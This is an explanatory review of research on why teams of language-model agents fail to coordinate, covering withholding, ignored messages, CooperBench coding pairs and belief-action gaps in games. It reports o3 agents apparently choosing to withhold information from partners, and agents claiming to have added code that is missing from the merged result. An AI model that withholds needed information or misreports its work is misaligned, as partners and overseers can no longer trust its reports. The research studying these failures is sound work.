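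In one condition, a program sent all the necessary requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In another, the program answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit their finished tasks. The scores are percentages of what a simple program achieves by requesting and sharing everything.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
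| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

The o3 agents could do the work when others supplied the information, but they supplied little themselves. Yadav and colleagues read the models' private reasoning and attributed the weak performers' failures to deliberate choices rather than misunderstanding, though they cautioned that such reasoning may only justify a choice after the fact. The models that had been withholding information did better when given a small bonus for sharing it.

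Withholding is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini. Without automation, it answered 95% of requests and scored half the maximum. Its score fell to 17.2% with automatic requests, even though they should have made its job easier. The program sent around 70 requests in the first round alone, so the agents may have had trouble keeping up. All the models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

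A better record of partners' beliefs might have helped agent 0 with the picture frame, but it would not have helped the o3 agents, because their partners had already told them what they needed to know.

### Choosing what to say

An agent willing to share information still has to choose what to say. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50%. Sharing those estimates doesn't change them, but if the agents tell each other the connector types, both learn whether the customer received the right one.

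In a test with 60 combinations of orders and products, combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Likewise, A should tell B that the function now returns UTC, not that B's rule is probably fine. B knows how its rule uses the function, so it can judge better than A whether the rule still works.

Which fact to send depends on what the partner is trying to find out. In a second test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions, and another had an error code to look up. Messages could total at most 64 tokens. A fixed rule that sent entries in order, without knowing the code, led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the agent with the code asked first, the other could send just the entry it needed, and all 100 answers were correct. The fixed rule also led to 100 correct answers when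 the code was public from the start.

Asking first stopped helping once Chu and Shen compressed the whole table to fit in one message. The benefit also depends on the agent asking properly. Gemma, one of the three small open models they tested, left the code out of its request in 32 of 50 cases, and it did slightly worse when it asked first than when the table holder sent entries blindly.

B also has no reason to ask about a change it doesn't suspect, but it can announce in advance what it is relying on. Saying "My rule assumes Berlin time" would help A in the same way the public error code helped the agent with the table. A would still have to remember the announcement when it changed the function an hour later.

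### What people leave unsaid

People also fail to pass things on, even when they can talk freely. In *Are you with me?*, a study at Tufts University, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) had twenty pairs of people search for objects in a video game. One player had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the other had binoculars but depended on the first for the descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels.

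The analysis found 1,447 discrepancies between the partners' pictures of the task, or about 18 per pair in each level. It sorted them into four types:

- omissions, where one partner's picture lacks something that the other believes;
- contradictions, where one believes something and the other believes the opposite;
- false beliefs, which conflict with the known facts;
- unsupported beliefs, which nothing confirms or refutes.

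Omissions were the most common failure, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare. Omissions were also the most consistent across teams and levels, while contradictions varied more. The pairs apparently didn't learn to share much more as they gained experience.

The count of omissions is uncertain because the method infers them from what a player's role implies they should know and what their conversation shows. If a photographer understood a description but didn't repeat it, the method could count that as an omission. The game also gave the two players different information by design, which makes omissions likely. Many may have been harmless, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out that teams can tolerate omissions when members can share knowledge on demand.

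A language model did the labelling. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz say that it updates the players' mental models as well as human annotators do, but they cite work that was still under review. To validate the labels, they compared two pairs, which is too few to establish a relationship. The pair with more discrepancies identified fewer targets, scoring 5 out of 19 points while the other pair scored 8. The same researchers had found in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) that language models make systematic errors in such labelling when a dialogue requires spatial reasoning or contains hesitations and slips of speech, and a dialogue between two people describing distant objects to each other will often do both.

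Pairs that averaged more discrepancies in their first three levels also tended to have more in their fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. The correlation doesn't show that early discrepancies cause later ones.

Research on group decisions gives firmer evidence that people share too little of what only they know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent substantially more time on information everyone had than on information only one member had. These groups were also less likely to find the right solution than groups whose members all had the full information. *Consilience* adds that groups of language models reproduce many of these failures. Juneja and colleagues report no human scores for *EnactToM*, so it is unknown how much worse the agents are than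 people there.

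## Receiving a partner's message and not building on it

Even if A tells B about the date function in time, B may thank A and then write the same code it would have written without the message.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) found that coding agents often work this way. In each of the benchmark's 652 programming tasks, two agents must add different features to the same program.

### Two features in one program

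Eight of the researchers wrote 199 small features for 12 open-source libraries, and tests for each feature. The average feature changes about 52 lines of code. Each task has two features that affect overlapping code. The researchers also wrote a solution containing both, so the features are known to be compatible, but their separate reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks.

Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the project, which its partner can't open. The agents can message each other at any time, and the harness adds each message to the recipient's next prompt, so the agents don't have to check for messages.

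When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes every test. In the baseline, one agent builds both features.

| Model | Tasks completed by one agent | Tasks completed by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
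| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues summarize the result as a 25% success rate for pairs of agents using the two best models, roughly half the solo rate. Their counts show a slightly smaller drop, with pairs completing 42% fewer tasks than a single agent with GPT-5 and 45% fewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The amount of work can't explain the drop, since each agent in a pair has only half as much to build.

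### What the messages achieved

Removing the message tool hardly changed the pairs' success rates. Splitting the results by merge method helps explain why. The program first tried a standard merge. If the result failed the tests, it tried again and kept both agents' versions wherever they conflicted. If that failed too, a small language model resolved the remaining conflicts. The table shows the percentage of tasks that had passed after each attempt.

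| Merge method | GPT-5, no messages | GPT-5, messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard merge | 13.9% | 20.4% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Keep both versions | 26.7% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Language model tidies up | 27.9% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

If the agents' work had been combined with only a standard merge, messages would have raised GPT-5's success rate by nearly half, because the agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines and so prevented clashes. But keeping both versions of clashing edits repaired about as many clashes without messages. The finding that messages don't help therefore applies to teams whose merge process repairs such clashes, and messages may help other teams more.

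No merge rule can settle a disagreement about what the code should do. One failed task involved a function in Jinja, a template library, that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option that decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. The first agent said that its option should be off by default. The second included both options in its own version to avoid a clash, but reported the first one as on by default, and neither agent noticed the discrepancy.

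The agents' instructions may have encouraged this, because they covered preventing merge conflicts, giving exact line numbers and dividing files into separate sections, but not agreeing on what the code should do.

Larger teams did worse in a small experiment with 46 tasks, where the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. If each agent independently succeeds about 83% of the time, two agents will both succeed in 68.6% of tasks, and four will all succeed in 47%. The observed 30% is well below that, so the larger teams probably had more trouble coordinating. However, the tasks came from only three groups of features, and *CoCoBench* (2026) found a much smaller decline in simulated physical tasks, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with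 four. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady as teams grew.

### Results with later models

Pairs of newer models still tend to do worse than a single agent, but the size of the gap varies widely. *Relic* (2026) reports that on 47 CooperBench tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 and a pair completed 13. Pairs of the same model completed 28 when they used Relic, a system for organising agent teams, so the model could do this work in pairs.

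The gap was much smaller in May 2026, when the benchmark's team reran the full set and let the pairs share code through git. The pairs had a success rate of 51%, compared with 56% for a single agent (CooperBench, 2026). The best single agent in the original experiment reached only 48%, so the agents had also improved, and sharing code may not fully explain the smaller gap.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, made the tasks harder to reconcile. In their "contradictory" tasks, two developers independently request changes to the same code that would break each other if simply combined. For example, both changes might use the same position in a function's list of arguments for different purposes. A solution that satisfies both requests always exists, and a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that saw both requests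 found one in 62% of cases. Two agents working at the same time without knowing about each other succeeded in 16%.

That drop is weak evidence about ignored messages, because those agents had none to ignore. Giving agents a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. They generally wrote to each other about the right things, but some read messages too late or never opened them, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. CooperBench puts every message in the recipient's prompt, so none can go unopened, yet its pairs of agents still failed.

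### Hearing a plan and coding as if it didn't exist

To find out why, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand. In one of them, two agents were adding code for filters, small functions that alter text as it goes into a template:

1. A announces that it will change a file called prompts.py and that its code will call get_global_filters(), a function that B is supplying.
2. B announces exactly where it will insert GLOBAL_FILTERS, presumably the collection of filters behind that function.
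3. The harness adds each announcement to the other agent's next prompt.
4. A writes its code as if B's code won't exist.
5. The merge fails.

Neither agent kept anything back. A even named the function it was going to call, so it had evidently taken in what B was doing when it wrote its message. Khatua and colleagues call this an expectation failure, one of three causes they assigned:

| Cause | Share of the 50 runs | What goes wrong | Example |
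|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent clearly says what it is doing, and its partner works as if it weren't | GLOBAL_FILTERS |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent doesn't do what it promised | An agent reports adding two parameters to a function, but the merged code contains only one |
| Communication | 26% | The agents don't exchange what they need to | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

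Only expectation failures clearly match what B does at the courier firm. In a typical commitment failure, the recipient builds on a message that is wrong. Some communication failures involve facts that nobody sent in time, like the cabinet number in *EnactToM*, while others involve messages that arrived but had no effect, like an unanswered question.

### How much fifty runs can show

The percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs. With so few runs, the true share of expectation failures could plausibly be from 29% to 56%. If expectation and commitment failures were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 16 would still occur by chance about half the time. The sample is good evidence that all three kinds of failure happen regularly, but it is too small to establish which is most common.

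The labels are also uncertain. Khatua and colleagues had human experts check a language model's labels for visible symptoms, such as duplicated work, and the experts agreed with the model in 48 of 50 runs. They report no such check for the causes, which they say require deeper interpretation. Other researchers have found that kind of judgement difficult. When experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) judged whether agents had properly established shared information, their agreement was only 0.398 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can also disagree about the detailed cause of a failure.

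Giving each run a single cause adds to the difficulty. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because a failure can have several interacting causes. In the Jinja task, for example, the first agent stated the right default, so the second could be said to have ignored it. But the first agent never asked its partner to confirm the default, so poor communication is an equally fair label.

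Some of these runs might have failed however well the agents coordinated. GPT-5 working alone failed 337 tasks, and pairs of GPT-5 agents failed 469. If the pairs also failed every task the single agent failed, those tasks made up 72% of the pairs' failures. A reader who looks for a coordination problem in a failed run may well find one, even where the code would have failed anyway. It would help if someone read successful runs in the same way, without knowing the outcome, and counted how often those agents also ignored their partners. If they did so nearly as often as agents in failed runs, ignored messages would be a less convincing cause of failure.

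### How often other agent teams ignore input

A much lower figure comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied seven popular frameworks for agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three of them matter here:

| Type of failure | Meaning | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it or recommended | 1.90% |
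| Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's reasoning points to one action and it takes another | 13.2% |

These frequencies come from 1,642 annotated runs. Ignored input is at 4.71% in an older chart in the paper, still far below the 42% in CooperBench. Withholding information is even rarer, although *AgentCollabBench* cites the paper as calling it a key failure.

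The figures from the two studies measure different things. Khatua and colleagues assigned every run they read to one of three causes, all related to coordination. Cemri and colleagues' 14 types also cover problems such as disobeying the task's instructions and repeating steps, so each type has a smaller share. The agents in the frameworks Cemri and colleagues studied also had less need to rely on reports about work they couldn't see. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), those frameworks gave agents a shared workspace and an orchestrator, a component that directs the team.

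The third row of the table may also include some ignored messages. If B mentions in its reasoning that the function returns UTC but then codes for Berlin time, an annotator could reasonably choose either label.

The choice of task makes a large difference too. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used Cemri and colleagues' categories to label conversations between small models, and found coordination failures in 67.8% of them. Training the models with rewards based on information reduced the rate only to 62.0%. Both percentages count every conversation with at least one coordination failure of any kind, so they aren't comparable with the 1.90% either.

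### Do agents distrust each other's reports?

Khatua and colleagues propose a hypothesis, the trust paradox, to explain expectation failures. Developers train language models to be cautious about claims they can't verify, since a user may be trying to mislead them. When A reports that it has added code at line 50, B can't check, because the code is in A's copy of the project. B may therefore give the report too little weight. The hypothesis has some support in their logs, where one agent told its partner that it couldn't verify the partner's changes.

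But their commitment failures suggest the opposite. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and then reported that it had done so. Its partner believed the report and built on it, but the check was missing from the merged code. A generally distrustful partner would have been less likely to make that mistake. If partners often report work they haven't done, some distrust is reasonable.

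In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) read transcripts from four models and found that agents generally accepted what other agents told them, including wrong claims. The researchers placed between 4 and 100 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours, and had them solve classic distributed computing problems, such as electing a leader or splitting into pairs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems in networks of up to 16 agents.

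In one run, four o4-mini agents had to choose coordinators so that every linked pair included at least one. All four were linked to each other, so they needed three coordinators, and three of the agents had agreed on this. In the last round, one agent, Jeremy, announced that the only links ran through him, so he alone should be a coordinator. Douglas and Stephen switched to his plan, although their own instructions listed neighbours other than Jeremy. Danielle spotted the contradiction and kept to the original plan, under which she wasn't a coordinator. The solution failed because Jeremy was the only coordinator left.

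In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents had to form pairs. Kyle told Dorothy that he had agreed to pair with Timothy, and Dorothy told Kyle that she was pursuing another neighbour. Both arrangements fell through, but neither agent contacted the other again. At the end, each still counted the other as unavailable, relying on a message that was out of date.

Grötschla and colleagues don't count how often agents accepted or rejected claims, and their models date from early 2025. Still, these runs would be surprising if agents generally distrusted each other's claims. The results may differ from CooperBench's because acting on a partner's message is harder in coding tasks. Douglas could adopt Jeremy's claim by changing a one-word answer, whereas a coding agent has to write code that depends on functions missing from its own copy of the project.

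That could explain the GLOBAL_FILTERS failure even if A believed B completely. get_global_filters() didn't exist in A's copy of the project, so a call to it would presumably have crashed the program when A ran its code. A would therefore have had a reason to write something that worked without B's code. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, agents that took turns on the same copy of a project, and so could see each other's work, succeeded in around half of cases. This result fits the explanation, though taking turns also removes the problem of working at the same time.

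The message may also get lost in a long context. A run can last 100 actions, and by the time an agent writes the relevant code, its partner's message may be far back behind file contents and test results. Or messages may be too vague to use, like the alert in Liu and colleagues' test, from which agents could learn that a file had changed but not how. Vagueness could help explain why messages brought so little overall benefit. But it can't explain the expectation failures if Khatua and colleagues labelled them correctly, because that label applies only when the partner was clear.

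An experimenter could separate these explanations by saving a run at the moment a message arrives, making many copies, and changing one thing in each:

| Explanation | Change to the run |
|---|---|
| Distrust | The harness adds a note that it has checked the partner's claim and found it true |
| Long context | The harness repeats the message, word for word, just before the agent writes the relevant code |
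| Vague message | The message gives the exact name, inputs and output of the partner's function |
| No code to run | The harness adds a working placeholder for the partner's function, labelled as a placeholder |

The test would measure whether the agent's next code fits its partner's. If only the note helped, distrust would be the better explanation. If only the placeholder helped, the agent probably believed its partner all along. Showing the agent its partner's code would be a poor test, because this provides proof, detail and something to run at once. For the same reason, the CooperBench rerun with shared git can't separate the explanations.

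Some copies should also contain false messages, to check that whatever makes agents use true reports doesn't make them as credulous as Douglas and Stephen. Even if the results clearly pointed to distrust, they wouldn't show that training models to be cautious had caused it. Researchers would need to compare a model before and after such training to show that.

### What the more successful pairs did

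When an agent sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues found a significant reduction at seven of eight levels of difficulty, so easier tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. Runs without conflicts also contained more exact references, averaging 32.6 mentions of line numbers compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. They had about two planning messages for every question, compared with 1.3. The higher proportion of questions in runs with conflicts was probably more a symptom of coordination problems than a cause.

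These comparisons are between runs with and without merge conflicts, and many of the conflicts could be repaired. The evidence on what distinguishes pairs that completed the task is a set of examples from successful runs. In some, the agents divided the work and both confirmed the division. In others, they reserved particular files or lines. In a third group, one agent proposed complete alternatives, each specifying what both agents would do, and its partner chose one.

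Khatua and colleagues say that the agents did these things without prompting, but the instructions called for early plans and exact line ranges. They didn't call for the confirmations or the complete alternatives, so those are more notable. At the courier firm, A could write: "Either I return UTC and you convert it to Berlin time before comparing it with 14:00, or I leave the old function alone and add a new one for UTC. Which do you want?" If B answers "The first, and I'll add the conversion to the collection rule", it has stated what the change means for its own code, whereas "Thanks" would confirm only that the message had arrived.

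An agent can still break a specific promise, as the missing check at lines 100 to 104 shows. Khatua and colleagues therefore recommend giving partners something they can verify. For example, an agent could paste the first line of its new function, which shows the function's name and inputs, into its message. The agents could then test whether their parts fit together before either reports that it has finished.

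## Noticing a partner's change and keeping the old plan

Suppose A tells B at 10:15 that it won't fix the code that calls the date function after all. If someone asks B who will add the conversion to Berlin time, B correctly answers that nobody will unless B does. But B doesn't act on what it now believes about A, and finishes its rule without the conversion, as it had planned before A withdrew its promise.

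The CooperBench runs can't show how often this happens, because nobody recorded what the agents believed when they wrote their code. A cleaner test records both what an agent predicts its partner will do and what the agent then does, in a game where the best reply is obvious.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An agent that always plays the winning move earns 1 point per round, while one that chooses at random averages 0. In a separate prompt, the models predicted the partner's move.

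| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Points lost per round | Points lost by acting on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The last column shows what a program would lose if it always played the move that beats the model's prediction. Llama 2 predicted its partner correctly in 92% of rounds but played only slightly better than chance.

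Riemer and colleagues argue that this makes most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken". Someone who expects rock will play paper, so psychologists can learn a lot about how people behave by asking for their predictions. Language models don't reliably act on their predictions, so benchmarks should also measure how they act. Juneja and colleagues did this in their household tasks, although the way they selected tasks makes the gap hard to interpret.

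DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly although it mispredicted over a third of the moves, so a benchmark based only on predictions would have underrated it. But it didn't adapt reliably to partners whose moves depended on its own. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with such a partner, it predicted 89% of moves correctly and still lost 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.2 for the learning program.

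### Did the models have a belief to use?

The test used different prompts for predictions and moves, which weakens the comparison between them. The prediction prompt listed the earlier rounds and stopped partway through a sentence about the partner's next move. After dozens of nearly identical lines, a model can complete that sentence by continuing the pattern. When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral a direct question instead, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. With step-by-step reasoning it fell to 33.5%, the same as guessing. Some of the gap between predictions and moves may therefore exist because the prediction prompt was easier.

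Riemer and colleagues also put information about the partner's next move directly into the prompt for choosing a move. Models still lost points, and a missing belief can't explain those losses. Mixtral lost 0.64 points per round when the prompt contained its own prediction, which was right 92% of the time. Llama 3 70B lost 0.24 per round when told what its partner was about to play. That was less than the 0.44 it lost without help, but more than the learning program lost, even though the program had to discover both the rules and the partner's habit.

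Part of the difficulty seems to be handling everything in the prompt at once. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 the partner's move and stressed that it should maximise its reward, it lost 0.15 points per round. Removing the table of payoffs reduced the loss to 0.10, even though the table shows which move wins.

An earlier experiment found a more successful remedy. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players each prefer a different concert but would rather go together than alone. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between the concerts, but it kept choosing its own favourite. Coordination improved significantly when the model had to predict its partner's move before choosing. Riemer and colleagues tried the same technique on open models and found that a large gap remained.

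### Objections to the argument

Game theorists could defend the models' play in rock, paper, scissors because choosing each move a third of the time is the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy protects against the worst possible opponent, whereas real partners are often predictable and imperfect.

Their results from Bach or Stravinsky answer this better. If the partner always chooses the same concert, matching that choice is an equilibrium and benefits both players, so neither caution nor generosity would justify going elsewhere. Mixtral predicted 97% of its partner's choices but still lost about 2 points per round, in a game where a match earns 7 or 10.

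Other objections concern how much the test matters. If a person makes the final decision, predictions may be all that users need. Riemer and colleagues accept this, but say it doesn't apply once a model acts on its own. They also accept that further training would probably solve these simple games, but reply that most services don't retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt from what is in its context.

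A separate argument from research on decision-making is that some prediction errors matter much more than others, so even an agent that always acts on its predictions can have high accuracy and poor results. If B correctly predicts 19 of A's 20 edits but misses the one to the date function, B ends up with a broken rule despite 95% accuracy.

The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and a current model would probably have no trouble beating a partner that always plays rock. The games are also simpler than shared work because the agent must make a new decision every round, whereas an agent in the middle of a long job may not reconsider its plan at all.

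### An agent that watches the other cook

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) examined that situation in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the basic version, described in *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan et al., 2023), the cooks put three onions in a cooker, wait, and serve the soup on a plate. In Goel and colleagues' version, they make burritos, which need rice, a tortilla, a clean plate, and either steak or mushrooms. Each cook can hold one item at a time, and they can't talk.

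A language model chooses a skill for the agent, such as washing a plate. Ordinary software then carries out the skill until it is finished, becomes impossible or reaches a limit of 30 steps. The partner may start a different job in the meantime.

The study compares two earlier kinds of language-model agent with a new one. ProAgent predicts its partner's intention when it plans, but a change in the partner's behaviour doesn't by itself interrupt its current skill. Hypothetical Minds writes down several theories about the partner's strategy and gives each a score v, which it updates by

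v ← v + 0.3 × (1 − v) after a correct prediction, and v ← v + 0.3 × (−1 − v) after a wrong one.

A theory with a starting score of 0 reaches 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row. Once a theory scores above 0.7, the agent stops generating new ones and uses it. A single wrong prediction then reduces the score from 0.76 to 0.23.

The new agent, BayesBeliefAgent, leaves the tracking of its partner to a small statistical program instead of the language model. It works like this:

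1. It forms an initial belief by counting the skills that the partner seems to have completed, and adding one to each count. If there were only two skills, and the partner had boiled rice three times and washed plates once, the starting probabilities would be 4/6 and 2/6.
2. It takes the skill it currently thinks most likely and calculates how probable the partner's recent moves would be under that skill. For this it uses its own movement software, in effect working out what it would do in the partner's place. A probability below 0.04 counts as a contradiction.
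3. It uses the partner's moves to update the probability of each skill by Bayes' rule, rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.
4. If there was a contradiction and some further conditions hold, it interrupts its own skill. The language model then receives the updated belief and chooses a new skill.

### One update with two skills

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that its partner is boiling rice, so it has started towards the sink to wash a plate. The partner then turns away from the pot and also steps towards the sink. The probabilities here are invented:

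| Partner's skill | Belief before | Chance of this move | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling rice | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.17 |
| Washing plates | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.83 |

The test uses the belief from before the move. If the partner were boiling rice, the move would have a probability of 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.04, so the agent detects a contradiction. If the agent updated its belief first, washing plates would become the most likely skill, the same move would have a probability of 0.60, and the agent would detect no contradiction. It would correctly believe that its partner was washing plates but would go on to wash a plate itself.

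One odd move doesn't always mean that a partner has changed jobs, so the agent interrupts its skill only if all of these conditions hold:

- its estimate of the partner's skill has stayed the same for three updates;
- it gave that skill a probability of at least 0.65 before the move;
- it is in the middle of a skill;
- it hasn't interrupted itself in the last six steps.

These conditions can also block a useful interruption. If the agent had been only 60% sure about the rice, the same move would have raised its belief in washing plates to 93%. But 60% is below the 65% threshold, so the agent would carry on towards the sink. The partner's next moves would fit the new belief, so they might not trigger the test either. The 30-step limit keeps such mistakes short.

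The test detects surprising behaviour rather than plans that no longer fit, so the agent might stop to replan when its partner switches from rice to steak, even if washing plates would be useful either way. The length of the observation also matters, because the agent multiplies the probabilities of up to ten moves. If each of ten moves has a probability of 0.72, their combined probability is 0.037, so fairly ordinary behaviour can count as a contradiction.

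### The belief-action gap

Goel and colleagues call the failure they want to reduce the belief-action gap. It is the share of decisions in which the agent has the right estimate of its partner's skill but chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement it:

gap = (decisions with a right estimate and an unsuitable skill) ÷ (decisions with a right estimate).

A hand-written table determines which skills are complementary. If the partner is washing plates, the agent can usefully prepare rice or a filling, or assemble a burrito. Doing the same task as the partner always counts as a failure. The table doesn't account for what the kitchen needs, so two cooks washing plates would count as a failure even if several finished burritos were waiting for plates.

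The results below are averages over three groups of partners. "With" means BayesBeliefAgent, and "without" means an agent that doesn't interrupt itself when its partner changes jobs.

| Measure | Open, with | Open, without | Ring, with | Ring, without | Forced Coordination, with | Forced Coordination, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the partner's skill | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
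| Belief-action gap | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Both doing the same skill | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Suitable skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

In the Open layout, the two agents identified their partner's skill almost equally well, but the gap fell by half. The paper's abstract defines the gap as a share of all decisions, and by that definition it would also fall by half, from about 32% to 16%.

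The paper labels the agent used for comparison ProAgent, but the caption of a more detailed table calls it a version of BayesBeliefAgent without interruptions. The differences in the gap also match those reported elsewhere in the paper for that version in all seven settings. The comparison isolates the effect of interrupting if the caption is right, but if the agent was ProAgent, differences in the prompts could explain part of the result. Both prompts include an instruction to avoid duplicating the partner's work, but only BayesBeliefAgent's lists the kinds of work that would complement the partner's estimated skill.

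The measure also applies only to failures that involve a belief about a partner. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures of agent teams, cautions that some coordination failures come from protocols, tools or system design and involve no such belief.

### Interrupting the plan or informing the planner

BayesBeliefAgent uses its belief in two ways, to decide when to interrupt a skill and as information in the language model's prompt. Goel and colleagues removed each in turn. Their partners were reinforcement-learning agents, trained by trial and error to have different preferences about logistics (plating and washing), cooking (chopping and boiling rice) or sourcing (fetching mushrooms and rice). The figures are average rewards:

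| Layout and partners | Both uses | Interruption only | Prompt only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 | 1,405 | 1,190 | 1,080 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,110 | 1,015 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 |

Interruption alone did better than the prompt alone in five of these six settings, probably because the language model runs only when the agent has to choose a skill. If the partner changes jobs two steps later, a correct belief can't influence the plan until the current skill ends. CoBel-World puts explicit records of partners' beliefs into prompts, but these also can't affect the plan while the model isn't running.

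Here the statistical program has the right belief, but the language model is not prompted for a new decision. The problem in rock, paper, scissors was different, because the model had the information when it chose and still chose badly. Interruptions can solve only the lack of a prompt, but they may reveal the other problem if the model then receives the right belief and still picks the wrong skill.

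The rewards vary so much that the individual comparisons are weak. In the Open layout with logistics partners, the standard deviations are 430 for interruption alone and 455 for the prompt alone. If these describe the 20 individual runs in each condition, the difference of 215 between the two has a standard error of about 140 and could be due to chance. Goel and colleagues give confidence intervals for the effect of adding interruptions to an agent that already has the belief in its prompt. These show a clear improvement in reward in two of seven settings and a clear reduction in the gap in five.

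### How often to replan

An agent could also keep up with its partner by replanning constantly. Goel and colleagues tested three simpler triggers: replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item, and asking a second language model whether to replan. Each entry gives the average reward, with the number of replans per episode in brackets.

| Layout and partners | BayesBeliefAgent | Every ten steps | Partner's skill or item | Language-model judge |
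|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51) | 1,370 (115) | 1,400 (98) |
| Ring, logistics | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
| Ring, cooking | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

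In the first row, BayesBeliefAgent replanned 2.0 times per episode, while the other agents replanned 43 to 169 times for a similar reward. Agents with a simpler replanning trigger earned more than BayesBeliefAgent in three of the six settings, most notably with cooking partners in the Open layout, where the agent that replanned every ten steps earned 515 and BayesBeliefAgent earned 337.

The reduction in language model calls is smaller than these counts suggest. An episode lasts 2,400 steps and a skill lasts at most 30, so the agent must choose a skill at least 80 times. BayesBeliefAgent's 2.0 replans evidently don't include those ordinary choices.

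The improvement is hard to explain. With logistics partners in the Open layout, the gap fell from 43% to 17%. About 65 of the 80 choices came with a right estimate, so the drop means around 17 fewer unsuitable skills, more than two interruptions could correct directly. The interruptions may have helped the cooks divide up later work better, but the paper doesn't show how, and some of the difference may be chance.

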